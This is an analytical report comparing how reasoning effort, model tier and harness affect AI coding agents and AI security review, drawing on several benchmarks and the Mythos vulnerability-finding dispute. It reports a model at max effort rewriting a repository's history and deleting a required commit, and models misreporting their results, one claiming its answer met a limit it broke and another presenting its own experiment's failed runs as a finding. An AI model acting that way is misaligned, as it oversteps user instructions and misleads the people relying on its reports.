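Extra effort on an easy task mostly adds cost. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, with the published fixes available, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. The agent made almost twice as many calls to the model and resent the growing conversation with each one. In the most extreme case across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that both solved.

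Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, averaging 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

Sun and colleagues used their existing results to estimate what would happen if an agent started at its lowest reasoning level and tried again at the highest only after an external check failed. This approach matched or exceeded the success rate of always using the highest level, for every model on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and reduced its cost by 17.4%. It also raised the success rates of the other seven models, but it increased costs for four of the eight, including an 88% increase for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

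Some of this advantage comes from having two attempts instead of one. The DeepSWE results make a fairer comparison possible, because every policy in the table allows a second attempt if the first fails. (For GLM-5.2, "low" means high and "top" means max; for the others, "top" means xhigh.)

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
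| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Two attempts at the top effort level did best for every model. For Sol, the average cost per task was $1.69 with the low-only policy, $3.80 with the mixed policy and $6.04 with the top-only policy. The mixed policy gave most of the improvement for about half of the extra cost.

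The table also has some of the best evidence that effort matters. With two attempts at each effort level, the top level removed 70% of Luna's failures, 50% of Sol's and 19% of GLM-5.2's. These are long tasks that require an agent to write working code, and Luna could do almost none of them at low effort. It would have been reasonable here to object that someone had tested a small model at a low setting.

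The same policy is hard to apply to code review because the policy relies on an external check to detect failure. Tests can show that a patch doesn't work, but no comparable test shows that a review has missed a defect. If a security team can't reproduce a reported crash, it can rerun the analysis, which catches some false alarms. But if the report is empty, the team can't tell whether the code is safe or the effort was too low.

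Sun and colleagues showed models each task's description and asked them to choose the lowest effort level that would be enough. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. Products that choose the effort automatically may do better, since they can use other information, but their makers need to show that they do.

### CodeRabbit's tests on pull requests

CodeRabbit tests new models on pull requests before deciding how to use them in its review product. These tests measure code review directly, but some comparisons change more than the reasoning effort. CodeRabbit also has an interest in showing that models need its software.

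CodeRabbit's *Opus 4.8 benchmark results for AI code review and code generation* provides the cleaner comparison. It used 100 open-source pull requests, grouped by complexity into trivial, minor and major changes. In the standard configuration, Opus 4.8 ran at medium effort on trivial changes, high on minor ones and xhigh on major ones. The alternative lowered the effort by one level for each group, to low, medium and high.

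Lower effort reduced precision from 34% to 30% and the actionable pass rate from 61% to 56%. The actionable pass rate, which resembles recall, is the share of pull requests on which the model clearly raised what a senior human reviewer would have flagged. Raising effort by one level removed about 11% of the misses and 6% of the false alarms.

Higher effort improved both measures here, unlike in the invented example with 10 defects. But a five-point difference on 100 pull requests is only five pull requests. If CodeRabbit ran each configuration once, the exact paired test would give p = 0.06 even in the most favourable case, where higher effort gained five pull requests and lost none. The result is consistent with either a modest benefit from effort or no benefit.

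CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) is harder to interpret. It tested about 100 known issues from open-source pull requests, with three runs of each configuration. Its headline figures compare Opus 5 at xhigh with the mix of models that CodeRabbit was using in production:

| Measure | Production mix | Opus 5 at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Known issues caught by an actionable comment | 61.1% | 55.2% |
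| Precision of actionable comments | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| Precision of all comments | 32.8% | 28.6% |

These figures show that Opus 5 at xhigh had higher precision and lower coverage than CodeRabbit's production mix. CodeRabbit writes that xhigh "bought a precision gain at a coverage cost", but the figures can't show that effort caused the difference, because the production mix used different models, including members of the GPT-5.6 family. Opus 5 at a lower effort level could have caught more issues or fewer.

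The test included three effort levels, but the reviewer profile also changed. Opus 5 used a "junior reviewer" profile at medium effort and a "senior reviewer" profile at high and xhigh. Counting every type of comment, the medium configuration caught the most issues but had the lowest precision, at 26.4%. According to CodeRabbit (2026), Opus 5 made 110 minor comments, or "nitpicks", at medium and 92 at xhigh, while the production mix made 23.

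This could mean that either higher effort or the senior profile makes Opus 5 more selective. Only the step from high to xhigh changed effort alone. On that step, output rose from about 8,100 to 10,800 tokens per call. But the junior configuration at medium produced more output than the senior one at high, so output did not rise steadily with effort.

Other comparisons of AI reviewers vary the model as well. DoorDash, a delivery company that built its own code reviewer, tested combinations of models on 105 cases. A combination whose main reviewer was GPT-5.5 at medium effort had the highest precision when severe defects were given more weight. A medium setting can therefore rank first, but the combinations also differed in their models and in whether a second model gathered context first. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) advises against using maximum effort for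 every session, but its published figures compare Astra with other models and don't test that advice.

### Why more effort might help

One proposed explanation is that a model at higher effort traces the code further, perhaps following a value from where it enters the program, through several functions, to the line where it causes harm. SWE-Test partly tests this, because it scores finding the right function separately from satisfying the condition inside it.

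With feedback, GLM-5.1 reached the right function on 47 tasks at low effort and 46 at high, so effort made almost no difference at that stage. It then took the branch in 32% of those cases at low effort and 50% at high. Without feedback, it reached the function on 34 tasks at low effort and 37 at high, and took the branch in 12% and 30% of them. Higher effort seems to have helped the model work out what the input had to contain to take the branch after reaching the function. If this carried over to vulnerability reports, higher effort would help more with judging whether an attacker can trigger a suspected flaw than with finding the suspicious code. However, the numbers are small and come from one model.

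Another explanation is that the model checks its work more. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of agent runs by what the agent was doing, such as planning a check or comparing a result with the expected value. On SWE-Bench Pro with the fixes removed, all eight models did more checking at their highest effort level than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at the two levels and on tasks they failed at the two levels. The labels may contain errors because they come from a language model that was also one of the eight under test, but the pattern was the same for every model.

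More checking doesn't necessarily change the result. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 solved at both effort levels, its average number of checks rose from 6.6 at low effort to 12.3 at the higher level. On the tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. An agent can only check its work against its own understanding of the task. In a DNA design task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at low effort. At its highest effort level, it reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's checker rejected the answer for breaking that limit.

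A reviewer could make the same kind of mistake. If it is wrong about which inputs an attacker controls, it can check a false finding five times without becoming more accurate.

### Why more effort might hurt

Higher effort can lead an agent to do work that nobody requested. In one task described by Sun and colleagues, GLM-5.2 had to clean a code repository. At max effort, it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep. Its lower-effort run passed. Cognition, which developed the FrontierCode benchmark, gave a similar explanation for Opus 5's slightly lower score at max effort. FrontierCode is especially sensitive to unrequested work because, according to *Introducing FrontierCode*, it tests whether a project's maintainers would merge the code. In a code review, the equivalent would be a long list of optional improvements, which lowers precision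 without breaking anything.

These cases show that the behaviour occurs, but not that higher effort makes it more common. In Latitude's hidden-test runs, Opus 5 was more likely to keep its change small at max effort than at low, which suggests the opposite.

Overthinking is another possible cause. A model may reach the right answer and then talk itself out of it, or keep deliberating when it could open a file. Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies that document overthinking on easy problems and in software agents. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. In their own data, agents at higher effort spent far more on tasks that low effort could solve, but the number of those tasks they failed was no higher than chance would produce.

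Stricter filtering could explain lower recall in code review. A model has to decide which suspected problems to report. If more reasoning makes it reject more of them, precision would rise, but recall would fall because some of the rejected problems were real. In CodeRabbit's comparison, critical findings fell from 35 with its production mix to 29 with Opus 4.8. CodeRabbit suspects that Opus 4.8 filtered out more findings because it takes instructions to report only severe problems more literally than earlier models did. CodeRabbit has not shown that filtering becomes stricter as effort rises.

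Latitude suspects that higher effort makes a model follow instructions more closely. If so, higher effort could help a coding agent and hurt a reviewer for the same reason. A coding agent told to change as little as possible would avoid unnecessary rewrites, while a reviewer told to report only severe problems would leave out real but less severe defects.

A tester could check this by running each effort level with two prompts, one asking only for severe problems and the other asking for every suspicion, with a severity and confidence rating for each. If high effort reports fewer defects than low effort only with the first prompt, the model is probably finding defects and leaving them out of the report. Changing the prompt and filtering the findings afterwards would then help more than changing the effort level. If high effort reports fewer defects with both prompts, the model is less likely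 to be leaving out defects it found, and the tester should look in the transcripts for abandoned searches or correct suspicions that the model later dismissed.

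## What happened when the model was changed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave access only to selected partners and described flaws the model had found in widely used software. Three security companies, AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security, then tested whether cheaper or older models could find two of the same flaws. All four companies had a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells models and the others sell security tools.

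### Finding two old flaws and recognising them

The two flaws were in the free operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD and had gone unnoticed for 17 and 27 years, respectively. In FreeBSD, a function copies data from a network request into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is harder to see because it has three parts. The code doesn't check one end of a range of sequence numbers, the numbers wrap around when they get too large, and the wrapped result can make the program write through a null pointer and crash.

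*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then each started from a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. They ran in Claude Code with a prompt that was essentially a request to find a vulnerability, and they could run the program to test their suspicions. A final agent judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

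The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. They don't report how many runs started from the file with the flaw, or how many of those missed it. Mythos's hit rate on that file is therefore unknown, which makes every later comparison with Mythos harder.

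AISLE replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took the vulnerable functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD and gave them to eight models, mostly small or with public weights. Each model got one request and no tools. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw. On the OpenBSD function, gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem and Kimi K2 worked out part of it, but the other six failed. One of them, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust.

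Fort, who founded AISLE, concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. He acknowledged that the models received the right function and often a hint, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound, so he called their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in an autonomous search. Anthropic's agents had to choose among hundreds of files before they could recognise a flaw.

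A reader on X pointed out another weakness in the FreeBSD result. When he gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired function, it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested seven models on the original and repaired versions, running all but one of them three times on each version. Every run on the original reported the flaw, but so did 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired version. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b called both versions vulnerable in every run, so their results don't show that they could tell the flawed code from the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six of its runs.

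For most of these models, the eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weak evidence that they understood the FreeBSD flaw. Many models' false alarms relied on the claim that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length in an unsigned type, which cannot hold negative values.

### The same flaws in a whole file

On 17 April, Semgrep published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), which tests the step that AISLE had skipped. It covers five models, each run eight times on each of two versions of the task. In one version the model received the whole file containing the flaw, and in the other only the vulnerable function. The prompt asked the model to find the vulnerability but didn't describe it.

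The table shows how many of the eight runs reported the right flaw as the main finding and explained at least part of how it works.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
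| Total (of 40) | 2 | 24 | 1 | 31 |

(Semgrep's totals, run-by-run results and written summary disagree slightly in places, mostly about DeepSeek. None of the differences changes the pattern.)

Giving the models only the function raised the number of successful runs from 3 to 55 out of 80. Some of that gain was automatic, because a model that sees only one function can't place the flaw in another. Semgrep didn't test repaired functions, so in some of the 55 runs the model might have reported the same flaw even if the code had been safe.

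Even with the OpenBSD function isolated, only three of 40 runs identified all three parts of the problem and called the code vulnerable. A fourth run, by DeepSeek, mentioned all three parts but concluded that the code was safe. When a run missed a part, it was nearly always the wraparound, which the hint in Fort's test was about.

Semgrep's headline claim that no model found either flaw without very revealing hints slightly overstates its data. GPT-5.4 made the FreeBSD flaw its main finding in two whole-file runs and explained part of the mechanism, which earned the same score as its eight function-only runs. The result also depends on counting only the main finding. Opus 4.6 got to the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight whole-file runs, but only after starting with a different bug, so a developer who read the whole report would have seen it.

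That developer would also have had to check other claims. In 71 of the 80 whole-file runs, the model listed a different bug first, and Semgrep doesn't say how many of those bugs were real.

The models' ranking reverses between the two flaws if a run counts as a success when its report identifies the right function anywhere. Qwen found the function in all eight whole-file runs on OpenBSD, and Opus never did. On FreeBSD, Opus found it seven times and Qwen once. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0002 and 0.01). A buyer who tested the models on only one of these flaws would have chosen the worse model for the other.

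Semgrep's test can't show that Mythos was better, because Semgrep didn't test Mythos. If Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw in 10% of the runs that start from the right file, it would still miss the flaw eight times in a row 43% of the time, which is the same result Opus got. A model that scores zero out of eight could have a true hit rate of up to 31%. Anthropic's thousand runs gave Mythos far more chances than Semgrep gave any model, although those runs were spread across many files.

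Opus 4.6 performed very differently in Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, where it found the OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Vidoc used an open-source coding agent and started from the right file, as Semgrep had. But the model first planned how to divide that file into chunks, and a separate agent then reviewed each chunk, with permission to open other files in the repository. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks. Vidoc says nobody picked the chunks by hand.

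Opus scored zero out of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test and three out of three in Vidoc's test (p ≈ 0.006). The weights were the same, so the difference can't come from the model. But Vidoc's method and scoring both differed from Semgrep's, and Vidoc counted any "equivalent root cause" as an exact match. Neither company reports its effort settings. Vidoc also doesn't count false findings from its chunk reviews, and when a file has 42 reviewers, each of them could raise a false alarm.

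The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 in Vidoc's test is weak evidence about the effect of tier. Both are large models, they come from different makers, and a result of three out of three against zero out of three has a p-value of 0.1. The two models did equally well on Vidoc's other three examples. Both found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run, and both got only partial results on flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

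Vidoc reports that scanning a file cost less than $30. A thousand files at that price would cost up to $30,000, more than Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD. Vidoc saved money mainly by knowing which file to scan.

### A small model on a whole codebase

AISLE then built a tool to do the search that its first test had left out. In *System Over Model*, Fort says the tool sends every file through the same steps. It asks a model to write a short security briefing on the file, then to look for flaws using the briefing, and then, in further requests, to try to reject each finding with the help of a text search of the repository. The tool doesn't run any code or decide where to look next. Its default model is GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest in OpenAI's range at the time.

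Fort tested the tool on the FreeBSD flaw, using the complete 1,653-line file from before and after the fix. He had already tested three of the models on the isolated function.

| Model | Function only: found the flaw | Function only: cleared the repair | Tool on whole file: found the flaw | Tool on whole file: cleared the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
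| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

With the tool, gpt-oss-20b raised no false alarm on the repaired code in any of three runs, whereas without it, it had raised one every time. It missed the real flaw in only one of three runs. Three runs per condition is very few, but the change suggests that reducing a small model's false alarms may be easier than making the model larger.

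This test also includes the dispute's cleanest comparison of tiers, because Fort ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in the same tool. The test used the Mythos flaw, an older flaw in OpenSSL (a cryptography library), and a possible flaw in FreeBSD's networking code that the tool itself had found.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | FreeBSD flaw from Mythos | FreeBSD networking flaw | OpenSSL flaw |
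|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The largest model succeeded in all nine runs and the smallest in five (p ≈ 0.08). The choice of flaws probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. GPT-5.4 nano was already known to be able to find the networking flaw, because it had discovered it. Fort chose the OpenSSL flaw from AISLE's earlier discoveries because the models detected it most reliably, and some of the others were not detected by any model. However, GPT-5.4 costs about twelve times as much per input token as nano, so nano could have made many more attempts for the same money, but with more false findings to check.

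Fort then ran the tool on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the tool's own checks. Fort used coding assistants to help review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Some were real, but Fort doesn't say how many, so readers can't calculate the precision. The maintainer of FreeBSD's network file-sharing code confirmed one finding and committed to fixing it. All of this work, including the tests and a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

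This is good evidence that a cheap model can find real bugs in a large codebase without someone pointing to the right function. It doesn't show that cheap models can replace Mythos, because Fort reports finding only the easier of the two original flaws. He scanned the OpenBSD kernel and sent its developers several possible bugs, but he doesn't claim to have found the 27-year-old flaw again.

### Haiku against Sonnet on code review

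The models in the security dispute came from many makers. Kumar and colleagues compared two tiers from one maker on ordinary code review and found that the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave these two models and three others the same prompt and 150 code changes, of which 100 had injected bugs and 50 came from real bug fixes.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
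|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Recall | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| F1 | 0.365 | 0.343 |
| F1 weighted by severity | 0.485 | 0.543 |
| Cost per review | $0.003 | $0.010 |

Haiku found more of the defects in the answer key than Sonnet did, but a smaller share of its findings was correct. Sonnet scored higher when severe defects counted for more, and also on F0.5, which favours precision (0.446 to 0.429). Haiku, the smaller model, therefore did better on this test only if recall matters at least as much as precision.

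Kumar and colleagues report no confidence interval for the F1 gap of 0.022. Haiku had 92 correct findings and Sonnet had 80, but how strongly this favors Haiku depends on how many findings they shared. If Haiku found everything Sonnet did and 12 more, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If Haiku found 40 defects that Sonnet missed and missed 28 that Sonnet found, the p-value would be about 0.18. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that 150 samples are too few to establish small differences.

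The answer key is a bigger problem. For the real bugs, it counts every block of code that a fix removed or changed as a defect. The paper's figures imply about 350 defects in total. If each injected sample has one, the 50 real fixes have about 250, or an average of five each, so a reviewer who found the single mistake that a fix repaired would have a recall of only 20%. This may partly explain why Haiku's F1 fell from 0.847 on the injected bugs to 0.066 on the real ones, and Sonnet's from 0.796 to 0.050. The researchers attribute the drop to larger and messier changes, which is also plausible.

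The models may have reviewed the bug fixes instead of the bugs. The paper describes the real samples as bug-fix pull requests and doesn't mention reversing them to reintroduce the bugs. If the models did review the fixes, the faulty lines were already marked for deletion, and a good reviewer had no reason to complain about them. We could then learn almost nothing about either model from their scores of 0.066 and 0.050.

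Some of the totals must have been counted in different ways. Haiku's recall is 29.3% alone but 22.6% when its findings are combined with Sonnet's, even though adding findings can't lower recall. Haiku's precision is at least 60% in each of the three programming languages but 48.6% overall, even though the overall figure can't be lower than the lowest of the three.

One possible explanation is that the combined and per-language results leave out matches decided by the LLM judge. The per-language table lists 61 correct findings for Haiku instead of 92, for a recall of about 17% and an F1 of 0.28. If the combined results use the same counting, adding Sonnet raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33, which would contradict the paper's conclusion that combining models makes reviews worse. This explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published figures, but they are reason enough not to rely on the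 combination result.

The same researchers' test on the Martian benchmark is better evidence, because people wrote its answer key and a different judge did the scoring.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found (of 136) | 56 | 30 |
| False findings | 116 | 55 |
| Precision | 32.6% | 35.3% |
| Recall | 41.2% | 22.1% |
| F1 | 36.4% | 27.1% |

A difference of 56 to 30 is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 if the problems are independent). Moving down a tier removed about a quarter of the misses. Of Haiku's 87 additional findings, 26 (30%) were real, which is nearly as accurate as Sonnet's findings. Sonnet seems to have stopped reporting when it could still have added useful findings.

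If so, the two models differed mainly in how sure they had to be before reporting a problem, and a different prompt might close the gap. Kumar and colleagues used only one prompt, from the review product VibeOps, where one of them works. Their 150-sample test also gave the models little chance to benefit from higher effort. Average output was 451 tokens for Haiku and 346 for Sonnet, which suggests that neither reasoned at length. The result is solid evidence against assuming that a larger model reviews better, but much weaker evidence about Sonnet at high effort in a harness that lets it read the rest of the code.

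### Tests with the models of autumn 2026

Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and the models in the April dispute are no longer current. Newer tests cover more recent models, but few involve code review.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even the two models ranked highest on Epoch's general index of benchmark results fell short, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee acceptable practical work. Because every model failed, this standard can't show what a customer gains by choosing a higher-tier model from the same maker.

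The tasks also limit what this evidence shows about software analysis. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the tasks included designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each meeting 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Code review involves both kinds of work, since a reviewer has to trace what the code does and then decide whether that behaviour matters.

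In that round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be familiar to anyone who tests effort settings. It set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

A model's overall ranking doesn't reliably predict how well it does at software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first across 206 tasks from fields including cybersecurity, finance and chip design, but was weak at software engineering.

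Two tests compare tiers within Anthropic's range, with opposite results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include long tasks from banking, law and consulting, which the models attempted at max effort. Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. The cheaper models scored higher, though the gap between Sonnet and Opus is well within the margins. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests models on real freelance projects, from architecture to web apps. People judged whether each result was as good as a professional's. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%.

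A higher tier might help more on freelance projects because one serious error can ruin the whole delivery. That would fit the opinion of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* considers Fable 5.2 hardly better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but worth using when a task is difficult, complex or long. The two benchmarks can't confirm this, since they used different models and very different tasks.

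In Huryn's bug-fixing test, the closest recent evidence on software, Sonnet 5.5 tied with Opus 5.5 at xhigh effort and beat it at max effort. None of these results supports a general rule that the more expensive model does better.

Whether a model is open-weight also doesn't predict its quality for long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rated the best open-weight model of October 2026 about as good at cybersecurity as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. A finding that open-weight models can't do something may therefore be out of date within a year.

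### Which tasks separate the tiers

Tiers differ least when the defect is familiar and the relevant code is short. In Kumar and colleagues' test, all five models found about 70% of the security defects, most of which were textbook mistakes in a few lines of code. Recall on logic errors was lower and more varied, ranging from 13% for GLM-5 Turbo to 25% for Haiku, with Sonnet at 20%. Four of the five found none of the performance problems, so paying for a better model would not have helped. Whether a database query is too slow depends on how much data it handles, which the changed lines rarely show.

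Rejecting a false alarm separates models more clearly, even in a short piece of code. Fort gave more than 25 models a Java snippet that seems to put a user's input into a database query but actually discards it. He describes the result as close to inverse scaling, because some small open models got it right and many expensive ones didn't. But a small model from one maker beating a large one from another is weak evidence of what moving up a tier would do, and within each maker's range the higher-tier model mostly did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three attempts, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Fort gave Opus a borderline pass and failed both Sonnet and Haiku. The exception was OpenAI's open pair, where gpt-oss-20b was right and gpt-oss-120b was wrong. Most models had only one attempt, and the snippet comes from a public collection that they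 had probably seen in training.

Models differ most in their ability to prove that a flaw is serious. Carlini and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic test that ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program's execution.

| Model | Grades 1 and 2 | Grades 3 and 4 | Grade 5 |
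|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Moving from Sonnet to Opus made hardly any difference, but Mythos caused more than twice as many minor crashes and was the only model to reach the highest grade (p ≈ 0.002). The benefit of moving up one tier evidently varies. A crash is easy to verify, so these counts depend much less on judgement than a list of suspected flaws does. But Mythos was newer as well as larger, and Anthropic had reason to emphasise the gap.

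Cloudflare saw a similar pattern in its own code, though it gives no figures. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos and other leading models through the same harness, on a project that covered more than fifty repositories. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they typically described a bug without showing whether anyone could exploit it, whereas Mythos went on to build and run a proof. Reports with a proof took less time to check. A security team with more suspected flaws than its staff can verify would probably gain more from the higher tier than a team that only wants a list of places to look.

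Effort changes how much tier matters. In Sun and colleagues' DeepSWE results, with two attempts per model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest tier, scored 57 percentage points below Sol, the most expensive, at low effort and 9 points below it at xhigh. Replacing Luna with Sol removed 58% of the failures at low effort and 32% at xhigh. Luna at xhigh also beat Sol at low effort.

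## How much depends on the code supplied, the tools and the harness

A small model at low effort can produce a poor review for reasons unrelated to its size or setting. Perhaps it never received the file that mattered, or it followed instructions written for another job. To test such an explanation, the tester holds the model and effort fixed and changes one other thing:

| Suspected cause | Change | Check |
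|---|---|---|
| Missing code | Add the file that would have corrected the error | Also try an unrelated file of the same length |
| Missing tools | Let the model search the repository and open files | Confirm in the transcript that it did |
| Unsuitable instructions | Rewrite the review prompt | Keep the code and tools the same |
| The harness as a whole | Run the same model in another harness | Set the effort explicitly in both |

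Adding the unrelated file shows whether a longer prompt alone changes the result. Even with this check, the test for missing code gives an upper limit on the possible gain from better context, because the tester already knows which file to add.

### Semgrep's August 2026 benchmark

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one class of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An application with this flaw doesn't check whether a user is allowed to access the record they request. A customer who changes the number in a web address might see somebody else's invoice.

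The answer key has 275 labels from four codebases. People reviewed every label and judged 144 to be real flaws. Most models ran in a minimal harness that let them explore the code, with a prompt that explained IDORs and suggested how to look for them. Mythos was available only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's harness.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
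| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | $9.38 |
| Kimi K3, on two hosting services | 76.3% and 76.5% | 24.4% and 21.8% | $8.62 on one |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 80.0% | 23.5% | $18.60 |
| Grok, four configurations | 69.0% to 76.7% | 16.0% to 23.5% | $1.83 to $5.43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 68.0% | 14.3% | $17.61 |
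| Mythos in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% | not given |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Recall in the plain configurations ranged from 6.7% to 38.2%. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna, the lowest tier, found the most flaws and Sol, the highest, found the fewest. Five weeks earlier, Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) had reported the opposite order for the same three models, with Sol at 25%, Terra at 20% and Luna at 19%. Together, these results can't support a claim that higher tiers do better or worse.

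The low recall for Mythos is hard to interpret. Claude Security looks for many classes of vulnerability, while the other models had a prompt about IDORs. Semgrep also scored Mythos with an LLM judge and the other models with fixed matching rules. It warns that the choice of rule changed its results enough to justify new runs.

The answer keys may also have differed. GLM-5.2 cost $4.29 per run and, according to Semgrep, $0.23 per real flaw found, which implies about 19 flaws. Semgrep reports a recall of 16.0% for GLM-5.2, which matches 19 flaws out of 119, whereas 19 out of 144 would be 13%. Most of the other plain results also fit a key of 119. Mythos found 20 of 144, so GLM-5.2 probably found one flaw fewer, although Semgrep says it beat Mythos on both measures. On a key of 119, Mythos's recall could be at most 16.8%, which would still leave it in the lower half of the table.

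Semgrep then tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and its recall varied 6.5-fold. With the plain prompt, recall was 24.7%. The highest recall in any harness was 72.2%, so if that was Sol's result, its lowest was about 11%. Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more than the model, because recall varied less between models in the plain harness.

Semgrep sells one such harness, Semgrep Multimodal. It uses conventional program analysis to list an application's endpoints, the places where it accepts requests, and then gives them to the model one at a time. This could plausibly raise recall, because Semgrep reports that models exploring on their own miss up to 90% of endpoints. But Semgrep gives an effort level for only two of the plain configurations and none for Sol, so part of the 6.5-fold difference could come from effort. The result also covers only one kind of flaw, for which listing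 every endpoint is especially useful.

### The same harness helps some models more than others

Semgrep's July results compare six models in both the plain harness and Semgrep Multimodal.

| Model | Recall, plain → Semgrep's harness | Precision, plain → Semgrep's harness | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% → 73% | 88% → 53% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% → 65% | 86% → 58% | 57% |
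| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% → 63% | 87% → 56% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% → 36% | 84% → 73% | 26% |
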